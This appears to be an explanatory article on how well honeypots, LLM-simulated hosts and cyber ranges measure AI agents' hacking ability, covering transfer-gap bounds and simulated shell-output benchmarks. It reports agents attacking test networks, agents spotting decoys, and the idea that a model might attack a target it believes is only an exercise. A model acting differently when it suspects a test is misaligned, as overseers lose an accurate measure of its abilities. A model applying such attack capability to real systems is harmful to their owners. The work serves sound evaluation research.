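# Do simulated and honeypot targets give valid measurements of AI hacking ability?

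## What counts as a simulated host, a honeypot and a cyber range

Evaluations of AI hacking ability measure how well a language model can break into computer systems. The model usually works as an agent. A program sends the model's commands to a target and returns the target's responses to the model, repeating this until the agent reaches its goal or its budget runs out. AI companies and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) run these tests to judge what an attacker could do with a new model.

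Evaluators want to know how often an agent would succeed against real systems, meaning machines, services and networks that people use for some purpose other than testing agents, but this is hard to measure directly. Breaking into somebody's computers without permission is a crime in most countries, and an owner who gives permission will rarely want the attack repeated many times while customers are connected. Real targets also change. Once an owner fixes a weakness, the next model faces a different system, and its score can't be compared with the previous model's. Evaluators therefore use stand-ins, and a score on a stand-in is useful only to the extent that it predicts success against real systems.

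Some stand-ins contain no computer at all, while others are near-copies of a company's live network. The Linux command `ls` illustrates the differences. It lists the files in the current folder, and people and agents both use it to explore an unfamiliar machine. The source of that list depends on the kind of target.

### One command, seven targets

An abstract simulator is a program that represents a network as states and actions. Microsoft's *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021) presents a well-known example, CyberBattleSim, as a "highly abstract simulation" for reinforcement learning, where an agent improves by trial and error against a score. The designer specifies the network's layout, the vulnerabilities and the machines that have them. The agent picks an action, and the program updates its record of who controls what. SecurityWeek quotes Microsoft's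 explanation that the simulation cannot execute machine code, so no exploit takes place in it. The agent also cannot run `ls`, because there are no folders to list; the designer could only add an action that stands for looking around.

A rule-based decoy has a command prompt. Cowrie, a popular open-source decoy, accepts logins over SSH and Telnet (two protocols for typing commands on a distant machine) and by default emulates a Unix system in Python. Its developers say it presents a fake Debian machine that imitates `ls`, `cat` and dozens of other commands without touching anything real. When an agent types `ls`, a Python routine looks up an invented list of files and prints it in the right format. This works only for commands that somebody has written a rule for, and a Cowrie contributor concedes that nobody could reprogram every Linux command by hand.

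A language model can replace the rules. The decoy passes each command to the model, along with earlier parts of the session, and the model writes what a terminal would plausibly print. For example, `ls` returns the names of files that don't exist. The advantage is that even an unusual command gets an answer. But *Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model also fills in whatever the description of the imitated system leaves out, so two runs may show quite different folders. *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such decoys, lists things that text alone can't produce, including network traffic, file creation and execution by the operating system's kernel. The model can print a convincing progress bar for a download without any network traffic.

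Both the rule-based decoy and the one with a language model behind it are simulated hosts: no working machine stands behind the prompt.

A honeypot is a decoy system that its owner sets up to be attacked, in order to detect or study the attacker. *Enabling an Anatomic View to Investigate Honeypot Systems* (2017) defines a high-interaction honeypot as a fully functional system that an adversary can completely compromise. When an attacker runs `ls` on one, a real operating system reads a real disk and lists the files stored there, which may be bait.

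A cyber range is a purpose-built network of working machines, usually virtual, for practising or measuring attacks. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) described how his team runs a range's machines inside a hypervisor, software that lets one computer host many virtual ones, on large physical servers. This allows the range to include Windows hosts, firewalls between parts of the network, and monitoring tools. Some ranges also include hardware. The SANS Institute built one for a NATO cyber defence exercise with nearly 70 physical industrial control devices and 100 virtual machines. On a range, `ls` returns a true listing of a virtual disk, and a file on it may be useful elsewhere in the network. In Ghanem's example, a PDF on one machine leaks information about the architecture of another part of the network.

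Another kind of target is the staging copy, a second deployment of a live system that engineers use to test changes. For AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, the institute's engineers ran agents on a staging version of their own research platform. It ran independently of the production system and held no real data, but its detection systems exactly mirrored those in production, and the weaknesses the agents found were also present there. An agent that ran `ls` would see roughly what a researcher at the institute would see, except for the research itself. According to Ghanem, good staging copies are scarce because the people who could maintain them would rather spend the time securing the real system.

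Last comes the production system itself, where `ls` lists somebody's working files and a careless command after it can destroy them.

This ordering is rough. A high-interaction honeypot may be a real server and still be unusual, because no employees log in and it has no neighbouring machines worth reaching. A cyber range has neighbouring machines, but its designers arranged them. Which is closer to a real system depends on whether the evaluator is studying how an AI breaks into one machine or how it moves through a company's network.

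### What is simulated in a simulation

The word "simulated" can be confusing because AISI also uses it for ranges made of working machines. It defines its ranges as "expert-built, simulated networks of hosts, services, and vulnerabilities", but only the company is made up. Zero Energy, one of the institute's ranges, models a fictional firm doing sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes real Windows systems on it, joined by Active Directory, Microsoft's software for managing accounts and permissions across a network. A correct exploit on such a range gives the agent control of a working system, whereas the same exploit on a simulated host only produces a line of text.

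"High interaction" is also an unreliable label, because it sometimes refers to the system a decoy runs on and sometimes to the exchange it can sustain. *A Survey of Honeypots and Honeynets for Internet of Things* (2021) notes that some researchers use the term only for real devices, while others include virtual environments that emulate complete devices. Vero and colleagues also apply it to decoys backed by a language model, on the grounds that these can keep up a long and varied exchange.

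A product's name doesn't identify the kind of target either. Cowrie can emulate a system in Python, use a language model to write the replies, or relay commands to a separate, working machine and log them. A result "on Cowrie" could therefore come from any of three quite different targets, and a single `ls` in the transcript might look the same on all of them.

### Honeypots as sensors and as laboratory targets

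Honeypots are much older than language models. Bridges and colleagues trace their defensive use to at least the 1980s. *Nepenthes Honeypots based Botnet Detection* (2013) repeats the security specialist Lance Spitzner's definition of a honeypot as an "information system resource whose value lies in unauthorized or illicit use of that resource". Early low-interaction programs such as Honeyd, which *HoneyDOC* (2024) describes as able to emulate several decoys at once, took few resources to run and were fairly safe, but they imitated little of a real system. Real machines were more convincing but more dangerous, since an intruder could use one to attack its neighbours, so *Design, Implementation, and Operation of a Mobile Honeypot* (2013) insists on close monitoring. By 2004, email spammers had a tool for spotting decoys.

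Language models looked like a way out of this trade-off. In December 2022 McKee and Noever tried ChatGPT on ten honeypot tasks, probably the first proposal to use a language model as a honeypot. Sladić and colleagues then built the first working version, a Linux shell simulated by GPT-3.5. Other groups soon extended the idea to databases, web servers and directory services, according to Bridges and colleagues.

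Most of these decoys were meant as sensors that the owner puts on the internet to detect attacks. A server honeypot offers no legitimate service, so the owner can treat any connection as an attack instead of searching a busy system's logs for hostile activity. The attackers are real and choose their own aims, but the owner doesn't know who they are. Bridges and colleagues divide them into scripted bots, language-model agents and humans, and find that the traffic reaching decoys on the open internet is mostly unsophisticated. The traffic is also brief. In a three-week deployment by Guan and colleagues, which the survey reviews, attacks that went beyond scanning averaged 2.96 commands on Cowrie and 5.83 on the best version with a language model.

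A honeypot sensor can record that something resembling an AI agent connected and what it tried, but it can't give a success rate for a named model, because its operator doesn't know how many other targets the attacker tried, what the attacker's goal was, or which model was running.

In a laboratory test, the evaluator gives a known agent a stated goal, a budget and a decoy to attack, and can repeat the run as often as money allows. *Honeyval* tests AI agents this way, using decoys that imitate 16 web applications. One reason it gives is that live deployment provides a sparse signal that researchers can't control. But laboratory attacks happen only because someone orders them, so these tests don't show how often such attacks occur in the world.

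### Scoring an attack that cannot succeed

Vero and colleagues state that their decoys have no access to system resources, so no exploit against them can succeed. Every agent would therefore score zero. An evaluator can still record tactics (which requests the agent sent and in what order), persistence (how many it sent before giving up, and at what cost) and suspicion (whether it reported that the target was a decoy). These records are useful to somebody designing honeypots, but they don't measure hacking success. Skilled agents may even show less persistence than poor ones, since they might recognise a hopeless target sooner.

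An evaluator who wants a success rate has to measure it outside the decoy. One option is a control task, a companion test that measures success. In *Honeyval*, the same agents also attack working versions of the same applications, and a program checks whether they broke in. Another option is to replay the agent's commands on a real machine configured like the one the decoy imitated. An evaluator could also plant a secret in the decoy and count how often agents retrieve it, though that tests searching more than breaking in.

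It would be a mistake to count a decoy's success messages as successful attacks, because they don't show whether the exploit was sound. Bridges and colleagues observe that a language model can simulate such messages. High-interaction honeypots don't have this problem because an intruder really can take them over.

### Two questions about validity

The first question about any such test is whether it measures hacking ability at all. Psychologists call this construct validity, an idea that *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) breaks it into parts that can be assessed separately. For example, content validity concerns whether the tasks cover every important aspect of the ability. Criterion, convergent and discriminant validity concern whether the results correlate with tests of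 similar abilities, and only with those.

AI evaluation has a poor record on this. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) summarises a review of 445 language-model benchmarks by Bean and colleagues: more than half used a contested definition of what they measured or gave no definition, and slightly under half had no reported validation. The review covers benchmarks in general, so it doesn't show that hacking tests are equally weak. But Ghanem's criticism of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent wins by finding a hidden string on a vulnerable server, is in effect about content validity. Many of these challenges involve only Linux, make every machine visible to every other, and require little reconnaissance. Defensive monitoring is rare. An agent could do well on them while lacking much of what an attack on a company requires.

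External validity is the extent to which a result holds on systems other than the one tested. A range can accurately measure how well a model hacks that range and still be misleading about other networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems to which it already had network access. The institute would not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems, because the range had no active defenders (people or programs that respond during an attack) and no penalty for setting off alarms.

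Tests on simulated targets can understate an agent's ability as well as overstate it. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the Zero Energy result as proof about any hardened organisation, but he also said the test network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

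With simulated hosts, problems of construct validity and external validity tend to occur together. Suppose an agent quits because a reply looks odd. Its low score partly reflects its ability to spot fakes, so construct validity fails if the evaluator meant to measure the ability to break in. External validity also fails, because the score is a poor guide to how the agent would perform against a real server that would never have produced the odd reply.

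### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

Nearly all of these tests measure capability, meaning the most an agent can achieve when told to attack. AISI states that it directed Mythos Preview to attack and gave it network access for that purpose. The model's three complete attacks in ten attempts are evidence of its ability under those conditions, but not evidence that it would attack a network during an ordinary job. Testing that tendency requires a different experiment, in which the agent could attack but nobody has asked it to, and the evaluator watches what it does. A decoy suits that experiment better than it suits a test of skill, because an unprompted attempt is informative even if it could never have worked.

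An agent's tendencies can still affect a test of its capability. Vero and colleagues told their agents to give up once they realised they could not reach the goal, and normally let them leave when they reported a honeypot. If an agent stops after twenty requests, the count doesn't show whether it ran out of ideas or still had plenty but judged the target a fake.

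## How a difference in output changes measured success

The replies of a simulated or honeypot target never match a real system's perfectly. If a simulated server gives a wrong reply one time in a hundred, the success rate measured on it might be off by one percentage point or by eighty. Probability theory gives an upper bound on this error, but for long attacks the bound is too high to be much use.

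### Comparing one reply

Suppose the same agent attacks a real server and one simulated by a language model, and so far it has sent the same commands and received the same replies on both. The next reply from either target can still vary, because a real server's reply may depend on its load and other users' activity, and a language model's output is partly random. Each target therefore has its own probability distribution over the next reply.

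The total variation distance between two distributions of replies is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of replies. Say the agent asks whether a database is running. The real server answers "running" 90% of the time and "stopped" 10% of the time. The simulated server answers "running" 85% of the time, "stopped" 10% of the time, and 5% of the time prints an error message that the real one never gives. The largest difference for any set of replies is 5 percentage points, so the distance is 0.05. A distance of 0 means that the distributions are identical, and 1 means that they have no reply in common.

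The distance also equals 1 minus the overlap, which is the sum of the smaller of the two probabilities for each possible reply. Here the overlap is 0.85 + 0.10 + 0 = 0.95, so the distance is 0.05.

### From one reply to a whole attack

Suppose that the distance is at most ε after every history the two targets could share, and an attack lasts at most H replies. The proof uses a coupling, which runs two random processes in one imaginary experiment so that they agree as often as possible while each still behaves as it would alone.

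1. Start a copy of the agent on each target and give both copies the same random numbers. As long as their transcripts match, they send the same next command.
2. Draw the two replies together. With a probability equal to the overlap, which is at least 1 − ε, both copies get the same reply. Otherwise each copy gets a reply from the part of its own target's distribution that lies outside the overlap. In the database example, both copies see the same answer 95% of the time; in the remaining 5%, one sees "running" and the other sees the error message.
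3. Repeat this while the transcripts match. The chance that they still match is at least (1 − ε)^2 after two replies and at least (1 − ε)^H after H replies.
4. Give matching transcripts the same verdict. The verdicts can then differ only in runs where the transcripts parted, and these make up at most 1 − (1 − ε)^H of all runs.

The difference between the agent's success rates on the test target and on the real system is called the transfer gap. The argument shows that

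|real success rate − measured success rate| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^H ≤ Hε.

The last step holds because the chance that at least one of H replies goes wrong can't exceed the sum of the separate chances.

With ε = 0.01, the bound grows quickly. The last column below shows the possible success rates on the real target if the agent succeeds in 40% of its attempts on the stand-in.

| Replies (H) | 1 − (1 − ε)^H | Hε | Possible real success rate |
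|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | about 30% to 50% |
| 50 | 0.39 | 0.50 | about 1% to 79% |
| 200 | 0.87 | 2.00 | 0% to 100% |

The stand-in gives a useful estimate over ten replies, but it rules out very little over fifty and nothing over two hundred. Vero and colleagues counted an average of 78.5 requests per attack on their language-model decoys, and at 78 replies the bound is 0.54. To keep the bound at 0.05 over 200 replies, an evaluator would need a stand-in that went wrong about once in 3,900 replies.

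An error rate of 1% is also too low for today's simulated hosts. *ReconPotBench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated command output with output from a physical Linux machine, and even the best language models matched the real output in only about 30% of replies. Another language model judged whether each reply agreed with the real one in meaning, type of information and form, so the score is not a total variation distance. The benchmark also used commands fixed in advance, so it did not measure any agent's success.

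### The simulation lemma

This bound is a form of the simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning. Kearns and Singh (2002) introduced it in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* for an agent that learns about its environment by acting in it. The agent builds a model of the parts it has visited often and plans inside that model, which makes sense only if a policy (a rule for choosing actions) earns about as much in the real environment as in the model. Kearns and Singh proved that it does if the model's transition probabilities and payoffs are close enough to the true ones. An evaluator who relies on a stand-in has the same problem, with the stand-in as the model and the attacking agent as the policy.

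In the original lemma, the permitted error shrinks with the square of the number of states times the number of steps. This makes the lemma impractical for computers, which have too many possible states. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* that one workstation's disk may hold a terabyte of state. Later versions remove the number of states from the formula by comparing whole distributions instead of individual probabilities. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) starts from the distance between the two distributions over entire trajectories, then splits it into errors at each step. This form suits hacking tests well because the transcript so far can serve as the state, even though the agent never sees the machine's full state, and the success rate is the probability of getting a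 successful transcript.

The factor (1 − ε)^H follows Lobel and Parr (2024), *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. Their formula has ε/2 in place of ε because they measure distance on a scale twice as large. Older proofs add a new error at every step, so the total can exceed the maximum probability of 1, which is how Hε reaches 2.00 in the table. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap, which declines smoothly from 1 towards 0. Their bounds for reward over many steps can look much worse than this one, because an early error affects all the rewards that follow. A hacking test scored only once, at the end, avoids that accumulation.

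Lobel and Parr also proved that their bound is tight, using a pair of toy environments that differ by a small leak at every step. In a hacking version, an agent always breaks into the real server after H replies, but the simulated server has a probability ε of hanging permanently at each reply. The agent then succeeds on the simulated server with probability (1 − ε)^H, and the transfer gap equals the bound exactly. No proof can lower the bound unless the evaluator knows more about the errors. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) similarly concludes that simulator builders should seek improvement by changing what they train the simulator to get right, because a tighter analysis would help little.

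### Why the true gap may be far smaller

The gap in success rates reaches the bound only if, in the runs where the transcripts diverge, the agent always succeeds on one server and always fails on the other. The actual gap is the share of runs that diverge multiplied by the difference in success rates among those runs. Suppose the transcripts diverge in 87% of runs, and in those runs the agent succeeds 40% of the time on the real server and 35% on the simulated one. The gap is then 0.87 × 0.05, or about 4 percentage points.

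When a simulated target's output differs from the real target's, the difference in success rates is often likely to be small, because most errors are probably in replies that don't alter the agent's next decision. For example, a directory listing may show the wrong date on a file the agent was never going to open. Taken literally, ε would equal 1 if a simulated host printed a machine name that the real one never uses, but hardly anyone would expect the attack to fail for that reason.

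An evaluator can allow for this by grouping replies whose differences don't affect the attack, then measuring distance over groups instead of individual replies. The coupling argument still works if the agent's later commands, the target's later replies and the final verdict depend only on which group each reply belongs to. If one wrong reply in twenty affects the attack, an ε of 0.01 becomes 0.0005, and the bound for 200 replies falls from 0.87 to about 0.10.

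Nobody can find this fraction by comparing outputs alone, because it depends on how the agent uses them. An invented version number may seem harmless at first but lead the agent to pursue the wrong weakness forty replies later. A more capable agent may also use details that a weaker one ignores, making the same stand-in target less accurate as models improve.

Errors that the agent never encounters don't affect measured success either. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that averages the distance over the situations the agent visits in the simulator. A decoy may imitate a mail server badly without affecting an agent that only attacks the database. But the average is specific to one agent, so an evaluator can't safely reuse it for a new model that explores different parts of the target.

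### When the verdicts don't mean the same thing

The fourth step of the proof relies on the assumption that matching transcripts receive the same verdict. Kearns and Singh state a similar assumption explicitly. They count a model as a close approximation only if both its payoffs and its transitions are close to the real ones. Lobel and Parr's bound has a separate term for the mismatch in rewards. When that term is at its maximum, the bound allows the largest possible error even if every transition is perfect.

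Simulated hosts can easily break this assumption by reporting successes that never happened. For example, one goal that Vero and colleagues set their agents was to delete a table from a database. Suppose a simulated host confirms the deletion, while a working application would send the same reply but leave the table in place. Because the replies are identical, they add nothing to ε. But a program that checks the working application's database would record a failure, while an evaluator who relies on the simulated host's reply would record a success. If 30 of 100 such attempts would have worked on the working application, counting the simulated host's confirmations could give a score of 100%. Requiring a deleted table would give 0%, because the simulated host has no table to delete. More realistic replies would not correct either score.

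The bound can also account for transcripts that would receive different verdicts on the two targets. Let ρ be the largest probability of this for any one transcript. The success rates then differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^H × (1 − ρ). With ε = 0.01 and ten replies (H = 10), raising ρ from 0 to 0.3 increases the bound from 0.10 to 0.37.

### Which way each error pushes the score

The bound limits the size of the transfer gap but does not give its direction. To find the direction, an evaluator has to distinguish false successes from false failures. A false success occurs when the agent succeeds on the test target but would have failed on the real system, and a false failure is the reverse. The measured success rate minus the real success rate equals the rate of false successes minus the rate of false failures.

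The table gives the likely direction for eight mechanisms. Some of these directions rest more on argument than on measurement. For example, Hicks and colleagues drew on a workshop of 25 specialists about agents that defend networks, so their points need some adapting before they apply to attackers.

| Mechanism | What happens on the stand-in | Likely error in the measured success rate |
|---|---|---|
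| Invented success | A reply reports that a failed attack worked | Too high if the evaluator scores the text; too low if a program checks the result and the agent has already stopped |
| Absent weaknesses | The target lacks a flaw that the real system has | Too low |
| Contradictory state | A reply conflicts with an earlier one | Usually too low, but uncertain |
| Cleaner output | The agent sees fewer irrelevant files, accounts and messages | Uncertain |
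| Missing failures and noise | Tools and connections work more reliably | Too high |
| Slow replies | The agent spends more of its time waiting | Too low under a time limit; little direct effect under a limit on steps |
| Missing defenders | Nobody blocks the agent or repairs the damage | Too high |
| Suspicion | The agent decides that the target is a decoy | Too low if it quits more often than it would on a real system |

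**Absent weaknesses.** Hicks and colleagues observe that real attackers often exploit assumptions that people made when they designed and configured a system. A designer who builds a stand-in from the same assumptions may leave out the resulting flaws, which would lower measured success. Planting an easy weakness would raise it, so this row covers only flaws missing from the stand-in.

**Contradictory state.** Simulated hosts often give contradictory replies. For each language model that Wang and colleagues tested, replies were inconsistent in at least 79% of the three-command sessions they scored. An agent may waste commands trying to reconcile the contradictions. It could also benefit from them if a host refuses access to a file but prints the contents several commands later because the model fails to account for the refusal.

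Bridges and colleagues list a lack of plausible, lived-in content among the common faults of decoys. Cleaner output makes a search easier, which raises the success rate. But years of clutter on a real machine may include a forgotten password or an old configuration file that an attacker could use. An evaluator who doesn't know what the clutter contains can't tell which effect is larger.

Hicks and colleagues describe a real network as one where each machine runs hundreds of processes at once and packets arrive out of order or disappear. A simulated or honeypot target without this noise and packet loss gives an agent less to recover from. Hicks and colleagues also warn that an agent may learn a simulator's artefacts during training and do very well there but poorly on a real network. This concern is weaker for a general-purpose language model that is new to the simulator, because it has had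 less chance to learn those artefacts.

Slow replies from a decoy can limit how much an agent does in a timed run. The decoys that Vero and colleagues tested had median response times between 3.3 and 13.7 seconds, depending on the language model. Two of their agents, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, had an hour for each run. At 13.7 seconds a reply, an agent that waited for each answer before sending the next request could receive at most about 260 replies in that hour. The average attack was much shorter, so the time limit may rarely have mattered. The researchers' own agent had a limit of 50 iterations instead, and waiting didn't use those up.

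On a target without defenders, an attacking agent can act conspicuously, repeat failed attempts and take its time without losing access. The defence agents that Hicks and colleagues discuss have a corresponding problem, because they risk being trained against attackers who are too simple or predictable. Missing users could raise or lower measured success, because people at work may notice an intruder but also leave behind accounts and open sessions for the intruder to use.

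Agents in *Honeyval* repeatedly cited slow replies, timeouts, inconsistent application behaviour and conflicts with earlier requests as reasons for suspecting a decoy. Such a flaw can therefore both waste an agent's time and lead it to leave. However, Vero and colleagues found no clear correlation across decoys between response time and detection rate.

Agents also suspect real applications of being honeypots, so only their extra suspicion of the stand-in distorts the comparison. In one test, Gemini CLI reported a honeypot in 33% of runs against a decoy and 26% of runs against working applications. If every report ended an attack that would otherwise have succeeded, measured success on the decoy would be 7 percentage points too low, rather than 33.

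Merely warning an agent about honeypots did not consistently change how often it exploited real applications. With the warning, the success rate of the researchers' own agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 55.0% to 68.8%, while Gemini CLI's fell from 91.2% to 88.8%. Suspicion that a target is fake could even make a measured rate too high, because a model that refuses to attack real organisations might attack a target it believes is part of an exercise.

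### Why the errors need not cancel

False successes and false failures cancel out only if they are equally common. They need not be, because their rates depend on different things, such as the time limit, the scoring rule and how readily the agent becomes suspicious.

Suppose one model would succeed in 40% of attacks on real systems. The stand-in's missing noise raises the measured rate by 15 percentage points and the model's suspicion lowers it by 15, so the measured rate is also 40%. The evaluator concludes that the stand-in is accurate. The next model would succeed in 60% of real attacks. It gains the same 15 points from missing noise but is much better at spotting decoys and loses 35 points to suspicion, so it also scores 40%. The test shows no progress even though the real success rate has risen by 20 points.

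The mechanisms also interact. An agent that becomes suspicious and leaves after ten replies never reaches the invented success it would have received at reply sixty, so fixing the cause of its suspicion could make the measured rate less accurate. For the same reason, an evaluator can't estimate each effect in a separate experiment and add the results. Even a correct total may include successes that would fail on a real system and failures that would succeed there. To correct an observed rate, an evaluator therefore needs to know how often each kind of wrong result occurs.

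## Simulated command output compared with real machines

Researchers can look for some of these errors by sending the same commands to a simulated host and a real machine and comparing the replies. No agent is attempting a task, so they can't count false successes or false failures this way. But they can see which kinds of reply tend to be wrong, which helps an evaluator decide whether a simulated host is good enough to use at all.

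### One command at a time

Most early comparisons treated each command separately. Malhotra (2025), in *LLMHoney*, paired 138 Linux commands with output from a real shell and had 13 language models try to produce the same output. Google's Gemini 2.0 came closest, but its average cosine similarity was only 0.405. (This measure compares the words in two texts and gives rare words more weight. Identical texts score 1, and texts with no words in common score 0.)

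Malhotra counted a reply as successful if either its cosine similarity or its Jaro-Winkler similarity, which compares characters and their positions, was above 0.4. All 13 models averaged more than 0.4 on Jaro-Winkler similarity, including CodeGemma, whose average cosine similarity was 0.079. A successful reply is therefore weak evidence that an agent would have learned the right thing from it. Malhotra also acknowledges that the study did not directly compare the models with Cowrie, the rule-based decoy.

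Ragsdale and Boppana (2026), in *Template Gap Reconstruction for Shell Output Simulation with Small Language Models*, compared output from Cowrie and several language models with a real target machine's output on 1,000 commands. They measured edit similarity, which is 1 minus the ratio of the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other to the length of the longer text. Cowrie averaged 0.354 and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini 0.488. The researchers had given Cowrie the target's kernel version, user, environment variables and files, so default settings don't explain its low score. Five small models averaged 0.789 after training on a million examples from the target. An evaluator can therefore imitate one particular machine much more closely by recording it at length, but anyone who can do that has a working copy of the machine and could let the agent attack it instead.

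Cowrie looks far better in *HoneyGPT* (2024), where it responded to 96.98% of the commands in a set of attack sessions. But that figure includes every response, whether or not a real machine would have given the same one.

Edit similarity gives every character the same weight, whether or not it matters to an attacker. Suppose a real web server returns `Apache/2.4.58 (Ubuntu)` and the simulated one returns `Apache/2.4.52 (Ubuntu)`. One character in 22 differs, so the similarity is about 0.95, yet an agent that relies on the version number may choose the wrong next step. The output of `date` would usually score lower if the two machines ran the command a few hours apart, although hardly any attack would depend on it.

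Ragsdale and Boppana's results show a similar effect. Their best method stores the parts of a reply that stay the same across machines, such as headings, and has the model fill in the gaps. When the researchers supplied the best-fitting template, overall similarity was 0.909 for replies that were 25–50% template and 0.949 for replies that were more than 75% template. Similarity for the text in the gaps fell from 0.865 to 0.797. The overall score rose because more of each reply was copied from the template, even though the model was less accurate on the remaining text, which includes the values that differ from machine to machine.

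Directory servers hold an organisation's accounts, and a simulated one can return replies with valid syntax but the wrong content. *Design and Development of an Intelligent LLM-based LDAP Honeypot* (Jiménez Román, Almenares-Mendoza and Sánchez-Macián, 2025) tested one on 65 requests. Before the model was trained on directory traffic, 92% of its replies had valid syntax, but only 51% contained the right kind of response, and its search results scored 10% for completeness. Training raised these figures to 100%, 100% and 81%. However, the completeness score depends only on how many entries come back and whether the reply ends properly, so a search for administrators could get full marks even if it listed people who don't exist.

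### Three commands in a row

Attackers usually send more than one command, so Wang and colleagues built ReconPotBench from sequences of three reconnaissance commands, which gather information about a machine without changing it. The benchmark has 1,032 sequences, 129 in each of eight categories. The researchers wrote the first command of each sequence and reviewed the other two, which GPT-5.4 wrote. The first command always retrieves information about the network, the second about related software and the third about related hardware. One sequence retrieves the addresses of a wireless interface called wlan0, then the kernel's network settings for it, then its driver and its position on the hardware bus. The researchers ran every command on a physical Linux machine and kept the output as a reference.

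Each language model had to act as a Linux machine, under the same system prompt. For the second and third commands it also received the earlier commands and its own replies, but never the reference output. GPT-5.4-mini then scored the results in three ways:

- Authenticity is 1 or 0 for each reply, depending on whether it agrees with the reference in meaning, type of information and form.
- Consistency is 1 or 0 for the whole sequence. One contradiction about an address, port, process or other named item makes it 0. Sequences that name no such items don't count.
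- Usefulness runs from 0 to 5 and rates how much the three replies together would help an attacker plan the next step.

Wang and colleagues tested Cowrie and 23 language-model configurations. The table gives a selection.

| System | Authenticity, 1st command | 2nd | 3rd | Mean | Consistency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cowrie | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 2.95 |
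| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 2.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 3.24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 2.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 2.83 |
| SecGPT-1.5B | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 1.20 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, thinking off | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.72 |

Every language model scored higher than Cowrie on usefulness and far lower on consistency. All ten proprietary models also scored higher on authenticity, but only 5 of the 13 open-source configurations did, so the claim in the paper's abstract that language-model honeypots outperform Cowrie on authenticity is too broad.

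### Why language models contradict themselves

Cowrie's rules probably explain why its output is consistent but often unrealistic. Many reconnaissance commands have no detailed rule, so Cowrie answers them with an error or a stock reply, which seldom matches a real machine's output and gives an attacker little to work with. A language model has trained on a great deal of terminal output and can write a plausible reply to nearly any command. But it makes up facts as it goes, and each new one has to be compatible with the earlier ones, whereas Cowrie's stock replies don't change.

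A system that reveals little has fewer chances to contradict itself. The two most consistent language-model configurations, SecGPT-1.5B and Qwen3-0.6B with thinking off, were among the four least useful. Revealing little may also partly explain Cowrie's 0.45.

In a made-up example of a contradiction, an agent runs `hostname -I`, which lists a machine's network addresses, and the simulated host prints `10.0.0.15`. The agent later runs `ip route`, which shows where the machine sends its traffic, and the host prints `default via 192.168.1.1 dev eth0 src 192.168.1.40`. The second output gives the machine's address as `192.168.1.40`, which is missing from the first.

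Each reply could have come from a real machine, and a judge could reasonably give all three full marks for authenticity. But the first reply should have included the address 192.168.1.40, so the consistency score is 0. An agent looking for neighbouring machines now has two nonexistent networks to choose from.

*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026), which also concerns language models that simulate terminals, distinguishes the visible screen from the implicit state: the working directory, environment variables and file system. A real machine keeps this state in memory and on disk, where commands read it. A language model with no separate record of the state has only the earlier text to work from. In the example, the first two replies mention no gateway, so the model has to invent one and work out that the gateway restricts which addresses the machine can have.

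Wang and colleagues give results by category only for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Category | Mean authenticity | Consistency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching connections to processes | 0.36 | 0.30 | 3.57 |
| States of port connections | 0.30 | 0.20 | 3.64 |
| Open ports and listening services | 0.36 | 0.18 | 3.40 |
| Service versions and components | 0.36 | 0.08 | 3.35 |
| Network interfaces and addresses | 0.25 | 0.04 | 3.17 |
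| Routing table | 0.18 | 0.03 | 2.93 |
| DNS configuration | 0.21 | 0.02 | 2.98 |
| Neighbours' hardware addresses (ARP cache) | 0.35 | 0.01 | 2.84 |

The model did better with ports than with routes or DNS settings. Once it has printed that port 22 is open, it can copy that number into later replies, but a route has to fit the interface, its address and the gateway, which may be scattered over several replies or missing from all of them.

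Matching connections to processes has the highest consistency, even though it also involves a relation. Linux tools usually print the port, process name and process number on one line, so the model may be able to copy the whole relation. Authenticity is a poor predictor of consistency, since the ARP cache has nearly the highest authenticity in the table but the lowest consistency.

### How far to trust the scores

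To check GPT-5.4-mini's judgements, two graduate researchers scored 416 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's sequences. They agreed with GPT-5.4-mini on 90.9% of the authenticity labels, 97.4% of the consistency labels and about 91% of the usefulness scores. The consistency figure is less impressive than it looks, because most sequences were inconsistent and a judge that labelled every sequence inconsistent would have agreed with the researchers about 89% of the time.

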